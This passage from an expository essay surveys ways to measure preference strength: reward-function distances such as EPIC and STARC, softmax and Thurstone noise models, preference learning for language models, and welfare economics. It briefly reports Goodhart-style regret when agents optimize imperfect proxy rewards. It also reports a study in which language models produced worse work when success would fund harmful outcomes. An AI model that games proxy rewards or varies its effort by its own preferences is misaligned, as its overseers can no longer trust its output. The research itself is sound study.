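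In another simulation, with a robotic arm, a reward function learned from preferences produced a return of 33, while one fitted directly to reward values produced 82. EPIC put the worse function slightly closer to the true reward, at a distance of 0.165 against 0.182 for the better one. DARD ranked them correctly, with distances of 0.064 for the worse function and 0.050 for the better one. But DARD becomes sensitive to noise if all the nearby moves have almost the same reward.

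*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) refines the averaging further with a method called SRRD, and compares it with EPIC, DARD and direct comparison on a 20 × 20 grid. It reports that SRRD did best when the reward functions differed only by shaping, followed by DARD, EPIC and direct comparison. The differences between the methods largely disappeared as the researchers added more random noise to the shaped rewards, since removing shaping helps only to the extent that the reward functions differ by shaping.

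### Removing redistribution too

STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances whose canonical representatives are the same for all shaped and redistributed versions of a reward function. One way to get a representative is to pick any fixed policy and replace each reward with the average over next states of

R(s, a, s') − V(s) + γV(s'),

where V is the value function of that policy. By the Bellman equations, this average is Q(s, a) − V(s), so the representative is simply the policy's advantage function. In the running example, with a policy that chooses uniformly at random, it gives 3 for left, −1 for right and −2 for the gamble. All the exits get 0, since the agent has no choice there.

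The STARC distance between two reward functions, computed after dividing by a norm, is 0 exactly when they rank all policies the same way. EPIC and DARD can give a positive distance between such functions. Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen with EPIC even when the two functions rank policies the same way in every environment. For DARD, they give an example with three states that follow one another in a fixed cycle, whatever the agent does. Two reward functions give 0 on all possible moves but differ on impossible ones. All policies are equally good under both, yet DARD gives a positive distance because one of its averages includes impossible moves.

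### Bounds on the worst-case loss

A small STARC distance limits how much someone can lose by optimizing the wrong reward function. Let R₁ be the true function and R₂ a substitute. Suppose someone switches from one policy to another that is at least as good under R₂. Skalse and colleagues prove that the resulting loss under R₁, divided by the range of J under R₁, is at most U times the distance between the two functions, for some constant U. They also prove that, for some such switch, this ratio is at least L times the distance, where L is a positive constant.

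The example in which the payment for leaving M falls from 12 to 2 illustrates these bounds. The altered values are 10 for left, 1 for right and 5 for the gamble. A policy that goes left with probability 4/9 and right with probability 5/9 is worth 5 under the altered rewards, the same as gambling, so someone who relies on them would accept a switch from this policy to gambling. Under the original rewards, that switch lowers J from 7.78 to 5, a loss of 2.78, or 56% of the range. No other switch that is acceptable under the altered rewards loses more. The two reward functions have the same optimal policy, so comparing only optimal policies would not reveal this loss.

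EPIC doesn't provide this kind of guarantee. Its upper bound on regret contains the size of the true reward function rather than the range of J. Shaping can make the rewards arbitrarily large without changing that range or any policy's regret, so the bound can become too loose to be useful.

These metrics were built to compare the behavior that two reward functions lead to, not to measure how strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) want a distance that is small if and only if it would be safe to optimize the learned reward function instead of the true one. Ignoring the scale of the rewards is an advantage for that purpose.

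Skalse and colleagues tested how well 223 ways of comparing reward functions predict regret, using 49,152 pairs of functions in randomly generated environments with 32 states and 4 actions. They defined regret as the loss, under one function, from following the policy that is optimal for the other. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC metric that used the same norm and distance formula. Eight of the ten best methods were STARC metrics based on a policy's value function.

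In large environments we can only estimate the distances, and the estimates can be far off. For a simulated robotic arm, the researchers estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward function and a shaped version of it, when the correct distance is 0. They estimated 1.71 between the true function and its negative, when the correct distance is 2. The estimates were still in the right order, with the reward function for a similar task and a random reward function falling between these two.

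STARC distances also apply to only one environment, because redistributed rewards are equivalent only while the transition probabilities stay the same. If the gamble's first move gives +1,000 for reaching L and −1,000 for reaching N, raising the chance of L from 50% to 51% raises the gamble's value from 5 to 25.1. With the signs reversed, its value falls to −14.9. Skalse and Abate prove that reward functions that are indistinguishable under one set of transition probabilities can be as far apart as possible under another, however small the change. The same is true of a change in the discount factor, unless the agent's actions don't affect where it goes.

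### The norm is a choice of unit

Skalse and colleagues allow any norm in the second step, including the range of J. The range doubles when the rewards double, and the range for the sum of two reward functions is never more than the sum of their ranges. A norm must also be zero only for the zero function. The range doesn't meet this condition on reward functions in general, because shaping can turn zero rewards into nonzero ones without giving any policy an advantage. But it does on canonical representatives, because if all policies are equally good, the representative is zero everywhere.

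Dividing by the range makes the gap between the best and worst policies equal to 1, so differences in J become differences in normalized regret. Karwowski and colleagues use this scale to study Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one when people optimize it. They set the worst J to 0 and the best to 1, and trained policies on imperfect substitutes for the true reward function. The true J first rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. The common scale let them define the size of the fall the same way across very different environments.

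Other norms give different numbers. The table applies four of them to the representative 3, −1, −2, counting each action once:

| Norm | Size | Left | Right | Gamble | Left minus right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sum of absolute values (L₁) | 6 | 0.50 | −0.17 | −0.33 | 0.67 |
| Root of the sum of squares (L₂) | 3.74 | 0.80 | −0.27 | −0.53 | 1.07 |
| Largest absolute value (L∞) | 3 | 1.00 | −0.33 | −0.67 | 1.33 |
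| Range of J | 5 | 0.60 | −0.20 | −0.40 | 0.80 |

Each of these numbers is the same for every reward function with this policy ordering. In every row, left beats right by four times as much as right beats the gamble. But the gap between left and right can be 0.67, 0.8, 1.07 or 1.33, and the agent's choices give no reason to prefer one of these values.

The choice of norm also affects the distance between reward functions. For the original rewards and the version that gives a reward of 2 for leaving M, the straight-line distance between the normalized representatives is 0.47 with the range of J as the norm and 0.64 with the L₂ norm.

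Skalse and colleagues prove that all STARC metrics agree up to constant factors. This follows from the bounds on W, the worst-case loss as a share of the range. If d₁ and d₂ are two STARC metrics, then W is at most U₁d₁ and at least L₂d₂, where U₁ and L₂ are the constants in their bounds. So d₂ is at most (U₁/L₂) · d₁, and swapping the two metrics gives the reverse bound. If one distance approaches zero, so does the other. Skalse and Abate therefore call their choice of norm and distance formula "not very consequential" for their theorems.

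The choice of norm can matter in practice, because two metrics that agree up to constant factors can still disagree about which of two learned reward functions is closer to the truth. In the test on random environments, replacing the L₂ norm with the L₁ norm in both steps raised the correlation with regret from 0.856 to 0.873. This supports using L₁ to predict regret in similar environments, but it doesn't make L₁ the correct unit for an agent's preferences, because multiplying all the agent's rewards by a thousand wouldn't change any normalized value in the table.

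## Whether noisy choices supply an absolute scale

An agent that always picks its best option behaves the same when all its rewards double, so its behavior can't reveal how large they are. But people misjudge their options, and engineers deliberately make learning agents try inferior actions. If an agent picks inferior options less often when it would lose more reward by doing so, the frequency of those choices might show how large its rewards are.

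### Softmax choice

The usual model of such an agent is softmax choice, also called Boltzmann-rational choice. In each state s, the agent takes action a with probability proportional to exp(βA*(s, a)), where A* is the optimal advantage. The inverse temperature β > 0 controls how sensitive the agent is to differences in value. The agent chooses almost at random when β is close to 0 and almost always chooses the best action when β is very large.

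In the running example, the optimal advantages are 0 for left, −4 for right and −5 for the gamble. Left is therefore exp(4β) times as likely as right. The logarithm of this ratio, the log-odds of left over right, is 4β.

| Rewards | β | Left | Right | Gamble | Log-odds of left over right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 0.5 | 82.1% | 11.1% | 6.7% | 2 |
| Doubled | 0.5 | 97.6% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 4 |
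| Doubled | 0.25 | 82.1% | 11.1% | 6.7% | 2 |

Behavior depends only on the product βΔ, where Δ is the difference in value between two options. If we double the rewards and halve β, every probability stays the same, so behavior alone can't distinguish the original rewards from the doubled ones. We can distinguish them if we know that β is 0.5.

### What softmax choices determine

Skalse and colleagues prove that, for a fixed β, a softmax policy determines the reward function up to potential shaping and successor redistribution. Positive scaling is no longer among the changes that leave the policy the same. If β is unknown, scaling must be included again, and the three changes together are exactly those that preserve the policy ordering. A softmax policy with unknown β therefore contains the same information about the reward function as the policy ordering.

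They prove the same result for maximum causal entropy policies, which maximize reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. These policies also use a softmax, but over values that include future bonuses. Suppose β is 0.5 and M has 100 exits that each give 12, while L still has one exit, which gives 20. The bonus raises the value of M from 12 to 12 + 2 ln 100, or about 21.2, so going right is worth 10.6 and the agent chooses it more often than left. The agent's log-odds therefore depend on the number of later options as well as on the rewards.

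People can also make mistakes when they compare trajectories. In the softmax version, the log-odds of preferring one trajectory to another are β times the difference between their returns. The log-odds are 4β for L over M and 6β for M over N, so the ratio of the two return differences is 2/3 whatever β is. An error-free ranking of L, M and N barely constrained this ratio. Noisy comparisons can therefore reveal more about an agent's preferences than error-free ones, even without lotteries.

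For a fixed β, noisy comparisons of whole trajectories determine the scale of the rewards, as well as everything that can be learned about them from choices between lotteries. Noisy comparisons of fragments determine the exact reward of every possible move, because they include comparisons with an empty fragment, whose return is 0. Skalse and colleagues warn that these results require unlimited data and depend heavily on the exact form of the noise. With many other kinds of noise, the size of differences in return can't be determined from choices in this way.

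### When the temperature depends on the rewards

An observer who guesses β wrongly can still recover the policy ordering. An observer who assumes β is 1 when it is really 0.5 infers a gap of 2 between left and right instead of 4, and halves every other gap too. Skalse and Abate prove that the inferred ordering is correct even if the temperature depends arbitrarily on the reward function, as it might if an agent chose more carefully, or more erratically, when the stakes were high.

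A wrong temperature is the only error in the softmax model that always preserves the ordering. If the agent's choices don't follow a softmax, the observer may infer the wrong ordering. The observer will still infer the right optimal policies as long as the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often.

Suppose β equals 2.5 divided by the range of J. For the original rewards, the range is 5, so β is 0.5. If the rewards double, the range becomes 10 and β falls to 0.25, so the agent's behavior doesn't change. We therefore can't infer the size of its rewards from its mistakes.

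If scaling an agent's rewards never affects its behavior, we can shrink them toward zero without changing what it does. If its behavior also changes continuously with the rewards, it must already be doing what it would do with no rewards at all. Skalse and Abate conclude that a model unaffected by scale everywhere must give the same policy for every reward function, unless it is discontinuous somewhere. A continuous model could avoid this by responding to scale only when rewards are close to zero, though they consider this unnatural. We should therefore expect most noisy agents to respond to the size of their rewards, but we can measure that size only relative to the noise.

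### Is βΔ a measure of strength?

The idea of using noise as a unit goes back to the nineteenth century, when Gustav Fechner proposed measuring sensations by counting just noticeable differences. Applied to preferences, it implies that two preferences are equally strong if the agent acts on them equally reliably. The psychologist Duncan Luce showed that softmax follows from the axiom that the relative probability of choosing two options doesn't depend on the rest of the menu. The economist Gerard Debreu gave conditions under which choice probabilities increase with utility differences, without specifying the function. Under those conditions, choice frequencies can provide the comparisons of differences that Suppes and Winet needed to build their scale.

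The product βΔ also does well on several of the earlier tests. It is the same for every reward function and temperature that produce the same noisy policy. It is additive, since the log-odds of 2 for left over right and 0.5 for right over the gamble sum to the 2.5 for left over the gamble. Adding another action at the start doesn't change these log-odds, but it can change normalized regret.

However, β may have nothing to do with what the agent wants. Someone who reads road signs in poor light will take more wrong turns but want to reach the destination just as much. Engineers often start a learning agent at a high temperature so that it explores, then lower the temperature, which raises β. If β rises from 0.1 to 10, the log-odds of left over right rise from 0.4 to 40. It would be odd to conclude that the agent's preference for left became a hundred times stronger because an engineer changed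 a setting.

A defender could compare only choices that one agent makes under the same conditions, so that β cancels in the ratios. This gives up the absolute scale, and the ratios are still reliable only if every comparison is equally noisy. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example in which this assumption fails. One pair of chatbot replies differs only by an obvious spelling error, while in another pair one reply contains dangerous medical advice. The spelling error matters far less, but it is so easy to see that people would choose the better reply almost every time in both cases.

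The measured strengths also depend on the link function, which converts differences in value into probabilities. Suppose an agent chooses left over right 88.1% of the time and right over the gamble 62.2% of the time. Under softmax, the first difference in value is 4 times the second. Thurstone's model adds normally distributed noise to the value of each option. If the noise is equally large for every option, the first difference is about 3.8 times the second.

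The two models also predict different rates for left against the gamble, 92.4% for softmax and 93.2% for Thurstone's model, but it would take thousands of choices to tell these apart. Their estimates of preference strength differ more for nearly certain choices. Under softmax, a preference that the agent follows 99.9% of the time is 13.8 times as strong as one it follows 62.2% of the time, compared with 9.9 times under Thurstone's model.

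### Asking people how much an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking people directly for the size of their preferences. They prove that no algorithm that learns only which of two replies is better can always find the language model that its developer would most prefer. Suppose one model is better on a medical question and another is better on a style question. Two developers can agree about which reply is better in each case but disagree about which improvement matters more, so they want different models. Their labels are identical, so the algorithm has to give both the same model.

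This theorem assumes that the labels contain no mistakes, so it doesn't rule out recovering strength from noise. Engineers try to do this with the Bradley–Terry model, which is softmax for two options. Besides the spelling example, Whitfill and Slocum object that real data sets usually contain only one comparison of each pair, so nobody observes how often people would choose each reply. They also argue that the strengths people report don't have the logistic distribution that Bradley–Terry implies. This argument is weaker, because the model specifies the noise within each comparison, not how strengths vary between comparisons.

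Five labelers stated how much they would pay for the better reply in more than 25,000 pairs. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with a mean squared error 55.92% lower than that of a model trained only on which reply was better. This shows that the amounts contain more than noise, although we would expect a model trained on them to predict them better.

A more independent test used pairs of language models that differed on only three prompts, so that labelers could also say which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts favored the right model in 90.27% of 401 cases, compared with 83.29% for training on ordinary choices. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on the amounts favored the right model 91.67% of the time, and training on ordinary choices did so 33.33% of the time.

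In a full training run on the collected data, the method that used the amounts people would pay produced the preferred reply 51.6% of the time, and the method without them 51.1%. When each comparison was weighted by what people would pay for the difference, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. The method that used the amounts did worse on differences of style (55.6% against 66.7%) because it gave more weight to differences that people considered important.

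These results are good evidence that stated amounts help with trade-offs, but the unit comes from money, not from the labelers' choices between replies. The labelers didn't have to pay the amounts they stated, and Whitfill and Slocum assume that utility rises by the same amount with each dollar. They also suggest dividing each labeler's answers by their standard deviation, which removes the dollar scale and leaves only how large an answer is relative to that labeler's others.

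### Separating value from noise with anchors

Another approach is to estimate the noise separately. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study a version of Thurstone's model in which each reply to a prompt has its own mean reward r and standard deviation s. The probability that people prefer reply 1 to reply 2 is

Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

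where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive constant leaves this probability unchanged, just as doubling the rewards and halving β does in the softmax model.

Fang and colleagues add two labels for each reply, recording whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a reply exceeds the low one 84.1% of the time and the high one 50% of the time. Its mean r must be 1, because half the distribution lies above 1. The low threshold must be one standard deviation below the mean, because 84.1% of a normal distribution lies above that point, so the standard deviation s is also 1. In general, two thresholds give two equations, which are enough to find r and s.

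The thresholds also set the scale. If we call them 0 and 10 instead, the same probabilities make both r and s equal to 10. In the experiments, the labels came from another reward model or from language models acting as judges, and the thresholds were quantiles of their scores. The unit therefore depends on how widely those scores are spread.

The researchers trained reward models on four data sets in which several annotators judged each pair. For a language model with 3 billion parameters trained on one of these, MultiPref, adding anchors from the judge DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench from 73.2% to 80.4%. On another benchmark, PPE-P, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 58.2%, still below the 59.3% of an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The anchors also weakened the correlation between the estimated means and standard deviations, as they should if the model is separating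 the two.

The noise in this study is disagreement between people, not one person's inconsistency. Nine out of ten annotators may choose a reply even if each prefers it only slightly, and annotators with strong preferences may split evenly. The fraction who choose a reply therefore measures agreement, and we would need a further assumption to infer strength from it.

### Utilities inferred from language models

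Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) also applied these methods to language models in *Utility Engineering*. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500 and asked which outcome the models would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders, combined the answers, and fitted Thurstone's model with a separate mean and variance for each outcome. Larger models had more consistent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples contained a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x.

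A good fit shows the choices are orderly, but the sizes of the utilities still depend on the noise model. Lotteries provide a separate check. Mazeika and colleagues compared each lottery's utility with the probability-weighted average utility of its outcomes, and found them closer in larger models. This is evidence that the differences in utility have roughly the right proportions, though it doesn't determine their unit.

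The study's best-known results are exchange rates. For GPT-4o, for example, the rate was roughly 10 lives in the United States to 1 in Japan. To calculate these rates, the researchers fitted a curve to the utility of different numbers of lives and looked for quantities with equal utility. An exchange rate is therefore a point of indifference, which stays the same if we stretch the utility scale. It doesn't show how strongly the model prefers one side of a trade when the two sides have unequal utility.

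*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) examines open models in which the noise is unusually easy to inspect. Before choosing its next token, a language model calculates a score, or logit, for each possible token. It then applies softmax to these scores at a temperature τ that the user sets. Researchers can read both the logits and the temperature directly, so we seem to know β in this case.

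Knowing the sampling temperature τ doesn't give an absolute scale for utility. Buchanan and Foster assume that logits equal utilities multiplied by an unknown positive constant κ, plus a term that is the same for every token in a given context. Choice probabilities then depend on utilities multiplied by κ/τ. Knowing τ tells us how logits become probabilities, but not how many units of utility correspond to one logit. Halving τ doubles all the log-odds without changing the model or its logits.

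In one experiment, 12 models chose between assets with different average returns and risks. All the models were averse to risk, and they ranked assets consistently. But changing an option's position in the menu could change its estimated value, and adding a clearly worse asset could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two to the other. The second effect violates Luce's axiom. The order of a model's preferences was therefore more stable than their strength.

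Averaging choice probabilities over both orders, as Mazeika and colleagues did, doesn't fully remove the effect of position on measured strength. Suppose the log-odds of choosing x over y are 2 without any position effect, and that listing an option first adds 2 to its log-odds. The model then chooses x 98.2% of the time when x comes first and 50% when it comes second. The average is 74.1%, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.05 instead of 2.

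Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether these utilities also affect the quality of models' work. The utilities they fitted for seven models predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate texts. They told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. This outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking.

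Judges who didn't know which outcome each prompt had promised compared 8,400 pairs of texts. Excluding ties, they preferred the text whose prompt promised the high-utility outcome 51.2% of the time, with a confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. The models could do better work, since directly urging them to make an effort produced the better text 76.8% of the time. Some consequences did affect their work, since they produced the better text only 40.5% of the time when success would fund something generally harmful, compared with a prompt that promised nothing.

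This is strong evidence against treating fitted utilities as general motivation, at least for these models and tasks. It doesn't show that the utilities mispredict choices. Mazeika and colleagues found that when the largest models answered open-ended questions, they named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The log-odds of a choice and the effort a model makes to bring about the chosen outcome seem to be different quantities.

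*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examines systems in which a language model makes judgments from a person's description of what they want. The paper pairs items with prices and assumes only that the utility of each offer is the item's dollar value, which can be any amount, minus the price. As the title indicates, the judgments still conflict with one another, so putting prices on options doesn't always give a stable scale.

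### Response times

Response times provide information that isn't in choice frequencies. People generally take longer to choose between options of similar value, so a quick choice suggests a large difference in value. Without assumptions about the noise, we can't even infer from choice frequencies which option a person prefers on average. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) uses response times to address this problem.

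Suppose a person's feelings about left and right vary from day to day. On 60% of days left is better by 1, and on 40% of days right is better by 4. The person chooses left more often, but on average right is better by 0.4 · 4 − 0.6 · 1 = 1. A softmax model fitted to the choices alone would wrongly assign left the higher reward. Response times can reveal the problem, because the person is faster when choosing right.

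Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that choices reveal the average preference if response times meet a certain condition. In this example, we could infer a preference for left if, for every time limit, the person had chosen left within the limit at least as often as right. The example doesn't meet this condition because the person chose only right within short time limits. Standard models of noisy choice in economics and psychology always satisfy the condition.

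Under the stronger assumption that the noise is symmetric, response times can also show a person's preferences between pairs of options that the researchers never offered. If the noise also has the same distribution for every pair, the researchers can predict how often the person will choose each option. In *Who Likes It More?*, Alos Ferrer and Garagnani (2025) use survey response times to infer the preferences of groups and measure biases in their answers.

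Using response times to measure preference strength assumes that larger differences in value lead to faster choices. Reading speed, habit and caution also affect response times, and people may deliberately take longer over important decisions. Even if the assumption is correct, response times don't provide an absolute unit. If a choice takes one second when the values differ by 4 and three seconds when they differ by 1, we can double the differences to 8 and 2 and still fit the same response times.

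## Whether the invariants measure strength or only describe choices

As long as at least two policies differ in value, anyone who knows the complete policy ordering, all the ratios of optimal advantages or all the normalized regrets can work out the other two. Any doubt about whether one of these measures preference strength therefore applies to all three.

### Three forms of the same information

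Suppose we know only the ratios of advantages in the running example: left's optimal advantage is 0, and right's is 4/5 of the gamble's. We can call the gamble's advantage −1, since that only fixes a unit. Right's is then −0.8, and a policy falls short of the best one by

0.8 · p(right) + p(gamble).

This formula ranks every policy. The largest possible shortfall is 1, so the formula also gives each policy's normalized regret. We can recover the ratios from the ranking by finding ties, such as the one between going right and a mixture of 20% left and 80% gamble.

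In longer tasks, the performance difference lemma replaces this formula. The policy ordering still determines every ratio of optimal advantages except those that involve states the agent can never reach, because no policy's value depends on what happens there.

Only complete lists are equivalent, since a terrible new option can change a single normalized regret without changing any of the old trade-offs.

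Ratios of return differences between trajectories can contain more information than the ranking of policies. Once we know that the agent prefers left to the losing gamble, we can set the return of left to 1 and that of the losing gamble to 0. The ratios then give 0.6 for right and 1 for the winning gamble, so the gamble averages 0.5, and we can rank every policy. When the environment involves chance, successor redistribution prevents us from recovering the ratios from that ranking.

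### A skeptical argument

A skeptic can argue that none of these quantities has anything to do with strength:

1. We can compute every invariant from the agent's ranking of policies, or of lotteries over trajectories.
2. Such a ranking contains only information about what the agent would choose.
3. Preference strength is something more than what the agent would choose.
4. Therefore, no invariant measures preference strength.

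The conclusion doesn't follow as it stands. The height of the mercury in a thermometer measures temperature because the two vary together, even though they are different things. Indifference probabilities might measure strength in the same way. To rule this out, the skeptic has to claim that two agents could make exactly the same choices and still differ in how strongly they prefer one thing to another. Every invariant would then have the same value for both agents, so it would be wrong about at least one of them.

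The premise about computation is true of both kinds of ratio and of normalized regret. It doesn't apply to measures based on noise, which use the frequency of choices instead of a ranking, but those frequencies are also facts about what the agent chooses. The other two premises are harder to assess.

### Can choices reveal more than an order?

It seems obvious that a ranking contains only information about choice. But the skeptic also needs this information to leave out strength, and that is less obvious. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, divide ordinalism, the view that utility is only a ranking, into three claims:

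- Utility functions only represent preferences.
- Preferences are only dispositions to put options in order.
- Choices only inform an observer about that order.

If preferences are only orderings, choices can't reveal anything more about them. But people who think preferences also have strengths can disagree about whether choices reveal those strengths. The economist Oskar Lange argued in 1934 that a person can compare one change between options with another. He and his followers thought only introspection could provide such comparisons. The philosopher Patrick Suppes, who with Winet built a utility scale from these comparisons, thought choices could provide them too, and more securely. Baccelli and Mongin call his position choice-based cardinalism. If Suppes was right, a full description of what an agent would choose may already include how strongly it prefers things.

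They test his position on three kinds of choice, asking in each case whether the agent really makes a choice and whether the choice really compares differences in preference.

Noisy choices fail as a way to compare differences in value between options. The statistician Leonard Savage gave the example of a boy who wavers between a pony and an ordinary bicycle, slightly favoring the pony, and between the pony and a better bicycle, slightly favoring the bicycle. Yet he never hesitates to take the better bicycle over the ordinary one. If he follows each slight preference 55% of the time, softmax predicts that he will take the better bicycle over the ordinary one only about 60% of the time, because the sum of two small differences is still small. Baccelli and Mongin add that economists developed the theory of noisy choice for people who have no stable ranking of options, or who make errors in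 acting on one. They think it would be strange to credit such people with a precise ranking of differences.

Choices between gambles fail to measure preference strength for another reason. Under Suppes and Winet's gamble procedure, an agent that prefers M for certain to an even gamble on L and N must prefer L to M less strongly than M to N, because u(L) − u(M) is then less than u(M) − u(N). Baccelli and Mongin reply, as Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa did in 1957, that algebra can't give utility differences a meaning that the axioms don't give them. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms only restrict how an agent ranks lotteries. They can support conclusions about its attitude to risk, but conclusions about strength need further axioms that mention strength.

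### Two agents that rank every lottery alike

Agents can make the same choices even when their preferences differ in strength. For example, suppose a risk-neutral agent values L, M and N at 10, 6 and 0 and maximizes expected value. A cautious agent values them at 100, 36 and 0 but maximizes the expected square root of value. The square roots of 100, 36 and 0 are 10, 6 and 0, so the two agents rank every lottery over these outcomes the same way.

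| | Neutral agent | Cautious agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Values of L, M and N | 10, 6, 0 | 100, 36, 0 |
| Indifference probability of M | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Step from M to L | 4 | 64 |
| Step from N to M | 6 | 36 |
| Ratio of the steps | 0.67 | 1.78 |

Even which step is larger differs between the agents. The 2/3 ratio we computed from indifference probabilities is correct for the neutral agent but badly wrong for the cautious one.

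The same result holds for powers other than the square root. If an agent values M 0.6ᶜ times as much as L, for any positive c, and maximizes the expected value of the 1/c power of its valuation, its indifference probability for M is still 0.6. The ratio of its steps is (1 − 0.6ᶜ)/0.6ᶜ, which can be any positive number depending on c. Without an assumption about the agent's attitude to risk, we can't learn anything about this ratio from its choices between lotteries.

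Baccelli and Mongin call von Neumann–Morgenstern utility "relatively cardinal," meaning that it is unique up to the choice of zero and unit only among functions whose expected value represents the agent's ranking. Other formulas represent the same ranking. For example, we could score each lottery by the square of its expected utility, which is what the cautious agent's values amount to.

This suggests replying to the skeptic that there may be only one agent here, which we have described in two ways. To show that there are two agents, we need to find something that the difference in values affects.

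Trades under certainty might provide it. Suppose each agent holds one M and one N, and can exchange either the M for an L or the N for another M. The neutral agent would gain 4 from the first exchange and 6 from the second, so it ends up with two Ms. The cautious agent would gain 64 from the first and 36 from the second, so it ends up with an L and an N. The agents choose differently even though chance plays no part. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that, of Suppes's three kinds of choice, only trades like these pass both of their tests.

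Nobody voluntarily accepts a trade that makes them worse off, so voluntary choices don't show how an agent compares losses. An experimenter can force a choice between such trades, as many experiments force choices in other ways. An axiom can also supply the missing comparisons: if moving up from M to L is a smaller gain than moving up from N to M, then moving down from L to M is a smaller loss than moving down from M to N.

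A more serious objection is that trades reveal strength only if the total value of an agent's possessions is the sum of their separate values. In *Reconciling Introspective Utility with Revealed Preference*, Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2005) object that attempts to derive strength from choices, for example through side payments or repeated choices, beg the question by assuming this kind of independence. Baccelli and Mongin acknowledge the problem for payments in money or work but think that exchanges of goods avoid it. However, the prediction in the example depends on the same assumption. If the cautious agent added the square roots of its possessions' values instead of the values themselves, it would score L and N together at 10 and two Ms at 12, and so make the same trade as the neutral agent.

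Maximizing expected return already means adding rewards over time and averaging them over chance. If a task let an agent that does this collect two outcomes one after the other, its choices between sequences would give the same scale as its choices between gambles. No choice in the task would distinguish an agent that values the outcomes at its rewards from one that values them at the squares of those rewards but chooses by the square roots of those values. A skeptic could still insist that the agent "really" values the outcomes at the squares, but the squares would affect its choices only through their square roots.

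### Harsanyi, Sen and Weymark

Welfare economists have argued for decades about whether such hidden values mean anything. From the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi presented two theorems as a defense of utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out the assumptions of his Aggregation Theorem:

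- For each person, the ranking of lotteries by how good they are for that person satisfies the axioms of expected utility.
- The ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall satisfies the same axioms.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

We can therefore represent the overall ranking by adding up people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, with a suitable choice of units. In Harsanyi's other theorem, a similar sum follows from what someone would choose if they had an equal chance of being each member of society.

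The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that a sum of these utilities need not be a sum of well-being. Suppose two people are exactly alike, so that comparing them raises no difficulty. Their well-being in L, M and N is 100, 36 and 0, but they choose between lotteries as the cautious agent does. One policy gives L to one person and N to the other, and a second policy gives both people M. Harsanyi's sum is 10 for the first policy and 12 for the second, so his theorem would rank the second higher, even though total well-being is 100 under the first and only 72 under the second.

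Harsanyi never accepted that there were welfare numbers separate from von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Sen granted that these utilities were important for predicting choices under uncertainty, but saw no obligation to use them whenever one discusses welfare. Harsanyi replied that basing policy on people's utilities while refusing to call them a measure of welfare was an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation." Sen also imagined a critic who complained that he couldn't relate Sen's welfare numbers to observed behavior. The character speaking for Sen agreed and said that the numbers came from introspection.

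Most economists seem to have sided with Sen, though not entirely because of the arguments. Sen regarded one of Harsanyi's results as "primarily a representation theorem." According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018), economists who already rejected utilitarianism tended to endorse this criticism without examining it further, while those who worked with utilitarian methods made little effort to answer it. The criticism became better known after Weymark surveyed the debate in 1991. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark conceded that two defenders of Harsanyi, John Broome and Mathias Risse, had pointed to a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he still found their defense inadequate on normative grounds.

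Greaves traces the disagreement to two theories of meaning and rejects both. If a word needed its own measurement procedure to have meaning, as Harsanyi may have assumed, "mass" in Newton's physics would mean nothing, because we can't define it without also using terms such as "force." Introspection alone can't give a word meaning either. If someone insists that a house must be either "blorg" or not "blorg", and claims to know which by introspection, we should suspect that there is no question to answer.

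She proposes that "well-being" had no definite numerical meaning before decision theory. She compares it to "size." Everyone can agree that one cubic package is bigger than another, but if its sides are twice as long, its faces have four times the area and it has eight times the volume. We can't say how many times bigger it is until we choose length, area or volume as the measure. Harsanyi chose one of the available meanings of "well-being" and proved something about it, which she thinks he was entitled to do.

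The same diagnosis fits preference strength. We may have no settled meaning for "two thirds as strong," and 0.67 and 1.78 may both be acceptable answers for the cautious agent. Length, area and volume are all real properties of a package, so to show that "strength" is ambiguous in the same way, we need at least one other real property of the agent that the word could refer to, such as the comparisons the agent would report from introspection or the trades it would make. If there is such a property, we can still define strength by indifference probabilities, but the definition gives us no reason to expect those probabilities to match the agent's reports or trades. If there isn't, 2/3 is the only candidate for the ratio.

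### When the two scales agree

In the early 1950s, economists disagreed about whether utility under risk had to measure preference differences. Bouyssou and Vansnick, in *‘Utilite cardinale’ dans le certain et choix dans le risque*, describe how Maurice Allais challenged expected utility theory at a meeting in Paris in 1952. He argued that a theory of risky choice needed a scale of value defined without reference to risk, and that it should also consider the spread of possible values around their average. He thought that if a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function existed, it had to match this scale, and expected utility theory then could not account for attitudes to spread.

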